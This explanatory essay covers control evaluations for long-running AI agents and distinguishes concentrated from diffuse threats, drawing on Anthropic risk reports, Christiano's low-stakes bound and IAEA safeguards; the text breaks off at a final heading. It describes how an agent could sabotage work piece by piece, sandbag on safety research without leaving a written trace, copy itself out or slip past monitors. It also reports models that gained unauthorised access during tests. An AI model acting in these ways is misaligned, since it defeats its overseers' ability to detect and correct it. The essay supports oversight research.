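# Concentrated and diffuse threats in safety tests of long-running AI agents

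## What is a control evaluation, and why are long runs harder to check?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions with tools, not only by answering. It can run code, open files or send messages, and it receives the result of each action before producing the next. Anthropic's study of how people use its models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses nearly the same definition. Each action is called a step. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of steps on one task, with their results.

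Suppose a company asks a coding agent one morning to make its billing program handle a second currency. The agent reads the invoice code and the rounding rules, edits a function, runs the tests, gets two failures and edits again. By late afternoon, it has taken 400 steps with no one watching, and it reports that the work is finished. Someone at the company now has to decide whether to use the new program, based on the changed code, the agent's report and a log of its steps, nearly all of which are routine.

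Four hundred steps is a lot compared with everyday use. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each user prompt led to around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred. That makes some 40 steps in all, with a person checking in after every ten or so. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic notes is a substantial share of activity, and the billing job is closer to that kind of work.

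### How long agents work unattended

Most stretches of agent work are still short. In Claude Code, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds at the start of 2026. But Anthropic found that the longest turns were growing fast, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Agents can run for much longer than that when people let them. The research group Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.7 rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code without access to the original code or the internet. The model finished in 14 hours; Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. In a November 2026 experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 worked around the clock for eight days and produced a working operating system, according to *Anthropic's new Claude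 Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* in the Hindustan Times. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, so individual runs may have been shorter than eight days.

Parallel work also complicates the measurement in ordinary offices. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was active for each of the company's employees. On June 11, 2026, Codex was active for a total of 2.5 hours for the median employee. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which is possible in one day only because those employees ran several agents at once. Use outside OpenAI was much lower.

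People still intervene when agents do long tasks. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But users approve individual steps less often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving to watching. That seems fair for a person sitting at the screen, but watching helps less with the billing job, where the company needs another way to find out what happened between nine and five.

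### The question a control evaluation asks

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would keep harm low even if the model behind the company's agent were trying to cause it. The company might also want to know whether the model does mean harm, which developers investigate by studying how it behaves in tests, what its training rewarded, and what researchers can make out of its internal workings. A control evaluation can be run without answering that question, just as a bank can count every till at closing time without first working out which cashier is a thief.

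To run a control evaluation, testers can set up a copy of the working environment, switch the safeguards on, and have a model attempt a specified harm while it does its ordinary task. In the billing example, they might tell the agent to add the second currency and also to slip in a change that sends some payments to the wrong account. They then count how often the harm gets through. They also have to count how much honest work the safeguards block or delay, because a safeguard that rejected everything would stop all harm but be useless.

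Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats a model's intentions and the safeguards around it as separate factors in sabotage, meaning an AI model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people review their work closely. It considers serious sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. The likelihood would then depend on how far the models have dangerous goals and how much people monitor them. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, to be "very low but not negligible", citing evidence that the model has no dangerous coherent goals, as well as internal monitoring and security controls.

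Neither kind of evidence is reliable by itself. A model that behaves well only when people are testing it would make the evidence about its goals misleading, so Anthropic must also argue that Opus 4.6 is not good enough at deception to invalidate the findings. A control evaluation doesn't require any conclusion about the model's goals, but it depends on how well the model plays the attacker. If the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs worse than it can, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. Safeguards that held against this year's model may also fail against a more capable one.

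Even people who are confident that today's models won't deliberately cause harm have a reason to want good safeguards. Anthropic's account of sabotage includes innocent mistakes that a model makes in particularly high-stakes situations. A check that catches a capable saboteur will probably catch many of these mistakes too, although a control evaluation does not measure that directly.

A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's work and scores how suspicious it is. The most capable monitor available may well be a copy of the agent, but if the agent intends harm, the copy may too. Overseers therefore often want a trusted monitor, which is built on a model they judge unlikely to work against them. This model is often weaker than the agent.

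The audit budget is the number of steps or runs that people, or an expensive reviewer, can examine. If the billing company's senior engineer has time to examine 20 of the 400 steps carefully, the audit budget is 20 steps. Resampling means having a model redo a step to compare the results. If the agent deleted a safety check at step 250, and ten fresh attempts from the same point all leave the check alone, the deletion is worth examining.

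The subject from here on is the principles of detection and the evidence for them, not the design of particular control protocols.

### Why length matters

Long runs are harder to check because there are more chances for harm to occur, the harm is hidden among more honest work, and the evidence of it is more spread out. This is true whether a single step does the damage or many small steps add up to it.

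If each step independently has a probability p of causing serious damage, the probability that a run of n steps contains at least one damaging step is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000, a ten-step exchange carries a risk of about 0.1%, and the 400-step run about 4%. Independence is a tolerable assumption for accidents, but it is too optimistic for a model that intends harm, because such a model can choose when to act. It could do 399 steps of good work and cause damage in the one step where it has the most access and the least scrutiny.

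Some steps also cannot be undone, so an alarm raised after one of them comes too late to prevent the harm, however accurate the alarm is. Anthropic examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 400 steps would contain about three irreversible ones. The true number for a coding job could be quite different, because the sample mixes many kinds of work and an AI model classified the actions.

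Long runs are also harder to check because they contain so many harmless steps. A monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless steps will raise four false alarms on average over 400 of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that it raises none is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or just under 2%. Nearly every honest run will therefore contain a flag, so the company learns almost nothing about a run from the mere fact that it was flagged.

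Reviewers could read everything in one run, but not in many. The Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed averaged 2,400 words of output for each chain of about ten actions. At that rate, 400 steps would produce about 96,000 words, the length of a novel, not counting the files and test results the agent received. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If all of those researchers did nothing but review, each would have to get through eight hours of agent activity in a little over two and a half hours.

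Honest work also often fails, which makes sabotage harder to find than the volume alone suggests. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the agents succeed at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If about two thirds of such tasks fail, broken code at the end of a long run is weak evidence of sabotage and more likely means that the task was hard.

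The least obvious of these difficulties is that evidence can be scattered across the run. At step 62 of the billing run, the agent opens a specification that requires the program to round each amount to the nearest cent. At step 190, it writes a function that drops fractions of a cent instead. At step 305, after a test fails, it widens the test's tolerance so that a one-cent difference passes. Programmers routinely do each of these things for good reasons, so a monitor that scores the steps separately might well pass all three. Together, the steps show that the program gets some invoices slightly wrong and that the test no longer catches the error, but they do not show whether the agent intended this.

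An engineer who picks 20 of the 400 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking any particular step. The chance that the sample includes all three of these steps is about 1 in 9,300. Here the engineer can skip the log and compare the old code with the new, which would clearly show both edits. This comparison only works when the harm is visible in the finished product, so it would miss a message that the agent sent at step 120, or data that it copied somewhere and then deleted.

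Sometimes nobody can review an agent's steps together. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic receives the requests one at a time and reports that it has no reliable way to link them into sessions. It can estimate how risky each action looks by itself, but it cannot reconstruct the longer sequences those actions form.

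## What separates a concentrated threat from a diffuse one?

A concentrated threat does its harm in one step, while a diffuse threat spreads it over many steps that overseers need to see together. Suppose the billing company can absorb $100,000 of losses in a year. Its agent could break that limit by sending one large payment to the wrong account, a concentrated threat that someone could stop by checking that step. It could also break the limit by overcharging customers by a cent on more than ten million invoices, a diffuse threat in which no single invoice would be worth stopping.

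Let hₜ be the harm that step t does, and let L be the most harm the company can tolerate. A threat is concentrated if a single step can have hₜ greater than L. It is diffuse if every hₜ stays far below L but their sum can exceed it.

Some harms take a handful of steps, which puts them between concentrated and diffuse. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses Z for the minimum number of individually bad actions needed to cause an unacceptable outcome. If the limit on total harm is L and no step can do more than ρ (rho) of harm, Z is at least L/ρ. An agent that can do at most $1 of damage per step therefore needs at least 100,000 bad steps to reach the company's $100,000 limit. Overseers can treat threats with a very small Z as concentrated, because they get only a few chances to step in.

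The classification also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that writes a script to alter ten million invoices and then runs it does all of the harm with one command. Buhl and colleagues leave open what should count as an action for an agent working inside a data centre. The period over which losses are counted matters too, since a loss of $400 is trivial in one run but adds up to $100,000 over 250 runs.

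### The harm of a single step

Harm is harder to add up than money, because the effect of one step can depend on the others. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. For example, details that a user shares with an AI system for separate tasks can reveal much more once someone combines them.

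A definition from Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, gets around this. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the agent does y at step t and then behaves as people intend at every later step. The harm of a step is the gap between what a well-behaved agent would have done, y*ₜ, and what this agent did, yₜ:

hₜ = Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)

Since Uₜ assumes good behaviour after step t, the value left after one step is also the starting value for judging the next: Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). When we add up all the hₜ, these terms cancel in pairs, leaving the difference in value between a run that was good throughout and the run that actually took place. The sum therefore counts all the harm exactly once, even if a late step is dangerous only because of an early one.

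### When only average behaviour matters

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced this definition to describe what he calls a low-stakes setting, where people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, leaving only diffuse threats. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem.

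In a low-stakes setting, overseers don't have to foresee every situation in which an agent might misbehave. They can let it work, review what it did, and retrain it on the reviews. If the billing company starts selling in a new country, its agent may handle the new invoices badly for a while, but retraining will correct this, and the bad period will be cheap because each decision in it is cheap. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that acts as people intend, within

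O(ρk√T)

- ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the value of the outcome.
- k is the delay before the agent learns, counted in decisions. The developer can train the model on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- O(…) means "up to a constant factor", which does not grow with T.

The limit on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions. With four times as many decisions, that limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves.

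The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies learners that make repeated decisions and see the loss from each. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that online gradient descent has regret of at most (3/2)GD√T after T decisions. After each decision, this method shifts the learner's settings a little in the direction that would have lowered the latest loss. D is the width of the range of possible settings and G is the steepest rate at which the loss can change, so GD limits the loss from one decision, much as ρ does. Large shifts reach good settings quickly but overreact to each new result, while small shifts overreact less but take longer to reach good settings. If the shift after decision t is proportional to 1/√t, the regret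 from both problems grows only as √T. This holds even if the next loss is unlike the earlier ones, and Hazan also shows that no method can improve on √T in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

Christiano's factor of k makes the bound looser than it needs to be. Suppose each step of the billing agent can do at most a dollar of harm (ρ), the company retrains it after every 400 steps (k), and it takes 100,000 steps in a year (T). Ignoring the constant factor, the bound ρk√T is about $126,000. But the agent would do only $100,000 of harm if every step were as bad as possible, so the bound is uninformative for the first year. It becomes informative only after k² steps, or 160,000.

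*Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see the result of each decision late. For convex costs, it reports regret that grows roughly as √(T + total delay), a rate that an algorithm from 2015 had already achieved. With a constant delay k, this is about √(kT), or a loss of about $6,300 for the billing agent. So if learning behaves as the theory assumes, retraining protects the company much better than Christiano's formula suggests.

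### What the argument takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the objective is good enough, meaning that the reviews reward the right behaviour. Buhl and colleagues extend the bound to the case where they do not always. Let ε′ be the share of decisions that the agent still gets wrong after training has done all it can. The bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to T. If the billing agent still gets 5% of its decisions wrong, at a dollar each, it loses $5,000 every year. After 160,000 steps, the total loss exceeds even the tighter estimate of the cost of learning.

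Retraining cannot remove errors that reviewers approve. A model that intended harm would try to make only errors of this kind, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each one has the worst effect it could have. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. He thinks AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people cannot understand what it is doing, since things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". Low stakes give people time to correct an agent, but they still have to recognise that something needs correcting.

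Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage by capping the number of errors that can add up. They imagine an agent that does AI research in a sealed data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends out a paper, and then loses everything when its developers reset the data centre. If 5% of the steps in a 400-step run are wrong, the run contains 20 errors on average. That would be tolerable if serious harm took 100 errors, but without resets, five runs could produce that many. Resets could still fail to prevent harm, because the agent might interfere with them, copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, and misleading statements in the papers could build up over a long time. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety case this way with current techniques.

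The bound also assumes that learning behaves as it does with convex loss functions, which have no bad local minima where the learner can get stuck. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, and Christiano acknowledges that such a bound is hard to prove for them. He expects something similar to hold anyway. He argues that if training fails to find the best model, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also said he would change his mind if experiments went against him.

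In some recent experiments, neural networks became worse at learning new tasks as training went on. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at it, the two smallest right after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that this loss of learning ability is much smaller when tasks change gradually, although Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw some of it even when the mix of languages stayed the same. Today's agents are built on far larger models, and the decline may start too late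 to matter for them, but it would be unwise to assume that an agent will always adapt as quickly as it did in its first month.

A more practical problem is that Christiano's argument uses feedback on every decision. Buhl and colleagues get this feedback by having AI systems debate each of the agent's actions, but the billing company's engineer can read only 20 steps in 400. If the engineer picks them at random and the developer gives each one twenty times the weight in training, the training signal stays correct on average but becomes noisier. This raises the limit in the basic bound without delay by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Random reviews can still support retraining if the engineer judges those 20 steps correctly.

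### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Nuclear inspectors have long drawn a similar distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines two kinds of diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity of material in a single action. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings.

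A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. A state could take all 8 kg in an afternoon or 32 grams a day for 250 working days. The glossary also counts a smaller theft as abrupt if it removes a large fraction of the declared stock in one action.

How quickly inspectors need to notice that nuclear material is missing depends on its conversion time, the time it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and 1 to 3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, the estimate is 3 to 12 months. These figures assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

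The IAEA therefore gives its inspection goal two components. The quantity component requires inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the whole material balance period. The timeliness component requires periodic checks during the year to rule out an abrupt diversion. Both are needed because a state that took plutonium metal the week after an accurate annual stocktaking could have weapon parts long before the next one, while frequent checks for large gaps could easily miss 32 grams a day. To find losses that small, inspectors apply statistical tests to a plant's accounts.

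An agent's overseers also need to catch a concentrated threat before the harm becomes permanent, and to measure total damage well enough to notice a diffuse one. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and have an agreed figure for how much is too much, but overseers have no equivalent way to measure the damage done by a changed line of code.

### Spread harm, spread evidence and lasting harm

People often call harm "diffuse" when the harm or the evidence of it is spread over many steps, and sometimes when the harm is slow enough to undo. The billing agent could do harm that has some of these properties but not others.

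| What the agent does | Where the harm is | Where the evidence is | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the customer database | One step | In that step | Yes, if it has a backup |
| Starts a routine-looking payment run with an account number it changed 200 steps earlier | One step | Across several steps | Only if the bank can recall the money |
| Posts one customer's private record on a public website each day | Many steps | In every one of them | No |
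| Rounds invoices wrongly and loosens the test that would have caught it | Many invoices | Across several steps | Yes, with refunds |

Harm spread across many steps can be easy to find. When an agent posts private records, each posting is plainly wrong, so a reviewer who sees any of them will recognise the problem. If the agent does this 250 times, an engineer who reads a random 5% of its steps is almost certain to see at least one posting. The same engineer has only a 5% chance of reading the step that deletes the database. With the rounding error, the engineer might read one of the relevant steps and still not recognise the problem.

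Li and colleagues focus mostly on cases where both the harm and the evidence are spread out. In one of their examples, a user repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant might make it harder for the user to consider any other view. Even someone who read the whole history might not be able to tell whether the assistant caused the change. If the user also became more isolated, the assistant might have contributed to the isolation, or the user might have turned to the assistant because of it. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not measure how often it happens.

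hₜ is smaller when people can undo the harm. Christiano's definition assumes good behaviour after the step, so if a well-behaved agent would notice and repair a mistake, hₜ includes only the effort of the repair. Deleting the database might set the company back a morning if it has a good backup, but might put it out of business if it doesn't. Backups can thus turn a concentrated threat into a minor one, provided that someone notices the deletion before the company overwrites them.

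If a single step does permanent harm, retraining the agent afterwards cannot undo it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes learning by pure trial and error as hopeless in this situation, because the learner cannot know whether an action it has never tried would be disastrous. The paper proposes giving the learner a supervisor it can ask for help. Diffuse threats can also do permanent harm. Although the company can refund ten million cents, it cannot make 250 customers' records private again.

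### Harmless steps that prepare a harmful one

Suppose the billing agent adds an option at step 40 that lets tests send payments to a different account. At step 130 it obtains permission to start payment runs, which it needs for a realistic test. At step 330 it sets the option to a real account, and at step 398 it starts a run that sends $2 million there. An honest agent might well have done the same things at steps 40 and 130, and the change at step 330 could pass for a mistake in a test.

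Christiano's measure assigns nearly all the harm to step 398. If the agent had behaved well from step 331 onwards, it would have corrected the account and no money would have moved, so the earlier steps have an hₜ close to zero. The harm from step 398 alone exceeds the company's limit of $100,000, so the threat is concentrated. Yet Z is 4, because the agent could not have caused that harm without the preparation. A harmful act can be concentrated even when the evidence for it builds up over hundreds of steps.

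The preparatory steps give overseers extra chances to catch the agent. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each of the three steps, it will flag at least one of them 27% of the time. If it also has a 50% chance of stopping the payment itself, the chance of at least one alarm before the money moves rises to 64%. In practice, the early flags will help less than this, because a reviewer who looks at the new test option will probably see nothing wrong with it.

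Blocking one step also achieves far more against a concentrated threat than against a diffuse one. If the company refuses the permission at step 130, it may save the whole $2 million, whereas correcting one overcharged invoice saves a cent. But the agent might find another way to start a payment. The IAEA handles this problem by analysing the plausible paths by which a state could acquire weapons material, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. On one such path, the state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it without declaring that it is doing so, and converts the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors can then plan checks for each stage based on how much time they would have left to notice it.

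A protracted diversion can be preparation for a single harmful act. If exactly 8 kg of plutonium were enough for a bomb and anything less were useless, a state that had taken 7.99 kg would have done no harm yet by Christiano's measure, and the last 10 grams would account for all the harm. Inspectors count kilograms instead of harm, so they can see progress towards a weapon before one exists. An agent's overseers could similarly keep a running record of the permissions it has gained and the checks it has weakened, both of which can accumulate while hₜ is still close to zero.

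## Which threats do AI developers put in each class, and what do they rely on?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes eight routes by which Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe. Each is an event, such as a hidden weakness in Anthropic's own code, that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rates each route by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single act would be. It doesn't think the list is complete, but it expects the vast majority of the risk to come from these routes or similar ones.

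The frequency rating is close to Z, the minimum number of bad actions that an unacceptable outcome requires. Low-frequency routes are concentrated threats, and high-frequency routes are diffuse threats. The complexity rating accounts for difficulty, which Z leaves out. An agent that needs only one bad action may still fail if that action is very hard to carry out unnoticed.

Anthropic also rates its reasons for thinking each route is unlikely to lead to disaster. Two of these reasons apply to every route: evidence that the model has no inclination to take it, which Anthropic calls a lack of propensity, and monitoring with related safeguards.

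| Route | Frequency of misbehaviour | Complexity of the hardest act | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code that later models could exploit | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
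| Copying itself to outside computers and operating there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's computers | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Swaying decisions within major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

For both high-frequency routes, Anthropic rates monitoring as weak and relies mainly on the model's lack of inclination. For the three low-frequency routes, it rates both monitoring and lack of inclination as moderate. Factors besides diffuseness can lead to a weak rating. Anthropic sees much less of what its models do inside governments than in its own offices. Monitoring is also weak against the launch of an unmonitored copy on Anthropic's computers, because even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

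A threat can change from concentrated to diffuse partway through. To copy itself to an outside computer, the model would need only a few highly suspicious actions, but to keep running there it would have to pay for or steal computing power and avoid detection for a long time. Anthropic classifies this threat as low frequency because it is easiest to stop during the copying.

### Sandbagging on safety research

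Anthropic uses its models to study how to keep AI systems safe, and a model acting to avoid human control might deliberately do this work badly. It could write buggy or slow code, pursue unpromising ideas, report false data or give the wrong explanation for a bug. Each act can be simple, but to cause a catastrophe the model would have to do such things very often while failing no more often than people would expect from its work in other fields.

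Anthropic's main argument against this is that such frequent misbehaviour requires a consistent motive. Something odd in one task might make the model temporarily hostile and ruin its work during that time, but it would not affect thousands of separate runs. A motive general enough to affect that many should also have shown up in the tests and trial use that Anthropic examined before release, and Anthropic found no sign of one.

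This argument depends on the tests being reliable, and they have missed sandbagging before. In one exercise, Anthropic instructed an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to show various odd behaviours and had an automated auditor look for them. The auditor found 7 out of 10. One of the three it missed was a passive form of research sandbagging that looked much like ordinary lack of ability. Ten cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the argument depends most on the tests catching this behaviour.

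Anthropic thinks it fairly likely that a model that sandbagged regularly would mention this in the reasoning it writes before acting, often enough for someone to notice. Models often leave important things out of this text, but Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 cannot carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding extra information in the exact wording.

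Sandbagging, however, may not need a long chain of reasoning. Someone who wants a project to fail would need a plan to forge the results, but could work slowly without one. Anthropic warns that when the task makes both the motive and the method obvious, the model might underperform without reasoning about it, leaving nothing for a monitor to find.

Overseers are left with the work itself, where they could look for safety tasks on which the model does worse than they would expect from its ability elsewhere. For that, they would need to know how well the model does on each kind of task when it isn't holding back. Anthropic is not confident that it could detect sandbagging this way, because fields of research differ so much in difficulty and in the infrastructure they use. It does see its models improve on safety-related tests in much the same pattern as on other tests, but a series of models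 that always held back by a similar margin would show that pattern too.

Training helps a little to prevent sandbagging. Anthropic rewards its models for success on varied programming tasks, which discourages sandbagging on those tasks and on others whose results are easy to check. It expects some of this effect to carry over to safety research, although it did not train Opus 4.6 directly for performance on safety tasks.

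Human involvement limits the damage. In February, no critical part of Anthropic's research commonly relied on Claude alone, so Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. A fourfold slowdown could still leave safety research far behind if the rest of AI development kept its pace. Anthropic gives human involvement little weight and expects this protection to weaken as agents do more of the research.

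### Targeted sabotage

A model could also sabotage safety research by tampering with a few important experiments or inserting a few very damaging bugs. A person who saw one of these acts would probably recognise it as wrong, so the danger is that nobody sees it. The model would have to find an experiment that matters enough, alter it without leaving obvious signs, and mislead researchers who try not to depend on any single result and who check a finding more thoroughly the more they rely on it.

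Lack of inclination is a weaker defence here, because an unusual situation could be enough to make a model sabotage one experiment, even without a motive that persists across thousands of runs. Anthropic considers it somewhat unlikely that such situations would coincide with the best opportunities for sabotage, but it cannot test every situation in advance.

Monitoring therefore matters more, and it doesn't have to catch everything. Anthropic expects that catching a few unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. Staff would also look for other sabotage and could reverse most of the harm if they found it reasonably quickly.

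In February, Anthropic reported that its automatic monitor read at least a tenth of prompts for most Claude Code users. Suppose the monitor reads a tenth of the model's work and detects half of the sabotage it reads. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 64% after 20 attempts and 90% after 45. If the model needs only one attempt, the chance stays at 5%. A low detection rate is therefore good enough only if the model has to try many times, or if one success does limited damage.

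This calculation assumes that every attempt has its own chance of producing a clear alarm. On that assumption, sandbagging should be the easiest threat to catch, since the model would have to do it thousands of times. But if the model underperforms without writing anything down, a monitor that looks for incriminating text will miss every instance for the same reason. Anthropic therefore limits its argument about safeguards to small numbers of acute acts and does not apply it to diffuse, simple misbehaviour.

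Tests of the model's ability to act covertly give this argument only limited support. In SHADE-Arena, a test Anthropic used, a model has to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning and a monitor could read it, and 16% when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic concludes that a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught.

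That is reasonable for a plan that requires several successes, since the chance of five in a row at 18% each is about 1 in 5,300 if they are independent. But an 18% chance is not reassuring if the plan requires only one success. Anthropic does not treat the result as strong evidence, partly because it did not train the model specifically for the task, so the model might have done better under other conditions.

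Anthropic also tried to measure whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to pass testing but still do so at least once after release. It could not get the model to perform this task properly and has no confidence in the result, so the ability that matters most for a single harmful act remains largely unmeasured.

### Gaps in the monitoring

In February, Anthropic's automatic monitors left out some internal uses of its models and all outside customers. Anthropic had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably its employees report bad behaviour. It had tested some of its monitors, but not the whole monitoring system from end to end.

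*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains why an end-to-end test matters. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. If a monitor flagged 80% of attacks and the filters discarded half of those, reviewers would see only 40%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of attacks that reaches human review.

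*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary, reports that by August the filters were passing about 50 runs a week to researchers for review. The monitors covered all of some kinds of internal traffic but as little as 0.02% of others. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

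### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) was the company's first analysis of this kind and covered the models Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025. It describes several ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, all with similarly low risk, and rates the overall risk as very low but not fully negligible. Bowman and colleagues wrote it as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks.

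That policy required a case about the risks from misaligned models only once a model reached a certain level of AI research ability. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level (Anthropic, 2026). But ruling out that a model had reached it had become so difficult and subjective that the company had already promised to write sabotage reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A new version of the policy, published in February 2026, required regular risk reports on all the company's deployed models.

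In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended. Anthropic still rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because Mythos Preview could do more and people let it work more independently. The model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered, so limited access could no longer rule out any of the routes. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed significant risks with this model, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

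The April assessment covers six routes. It leaves out harm at other AI developers and in governments, because only a small group of outside customers had access to the model. It also leaves out honest mistakes, which the February report had included when the stakes were high. Excluding honest mistakes makes diffuse sandbagging harder to measure, because a buggy function counts as part of the threat only if the model wrote it badly on purpose, and someone who sees only the code can't tell whether it did.

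On June 25, Anthropic corrected the system card (the document that describes a model and its safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk in its summary from "low" to "very low". In August, the company raised its rating to "low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those incidents. In three of them, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet during tests, and the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards in all four cases. Anthropic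 saw two problems with the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

None of this suggests that sandbagging has become more common. The incidents involved conspicuous acts against real systems, and according to the August commentary, Anthropic still thought its formal argument probably supported a rating of "very low". The higher rating is a precaution and covers all the routes together.

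The incidents weaken the claim that a few detected attempts would be enough, because someone has to detect them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, three of which led to break-ins. Anthropic did not notice until it carried out a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice other misbehaviour.

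### How the August report treats diffuse threats

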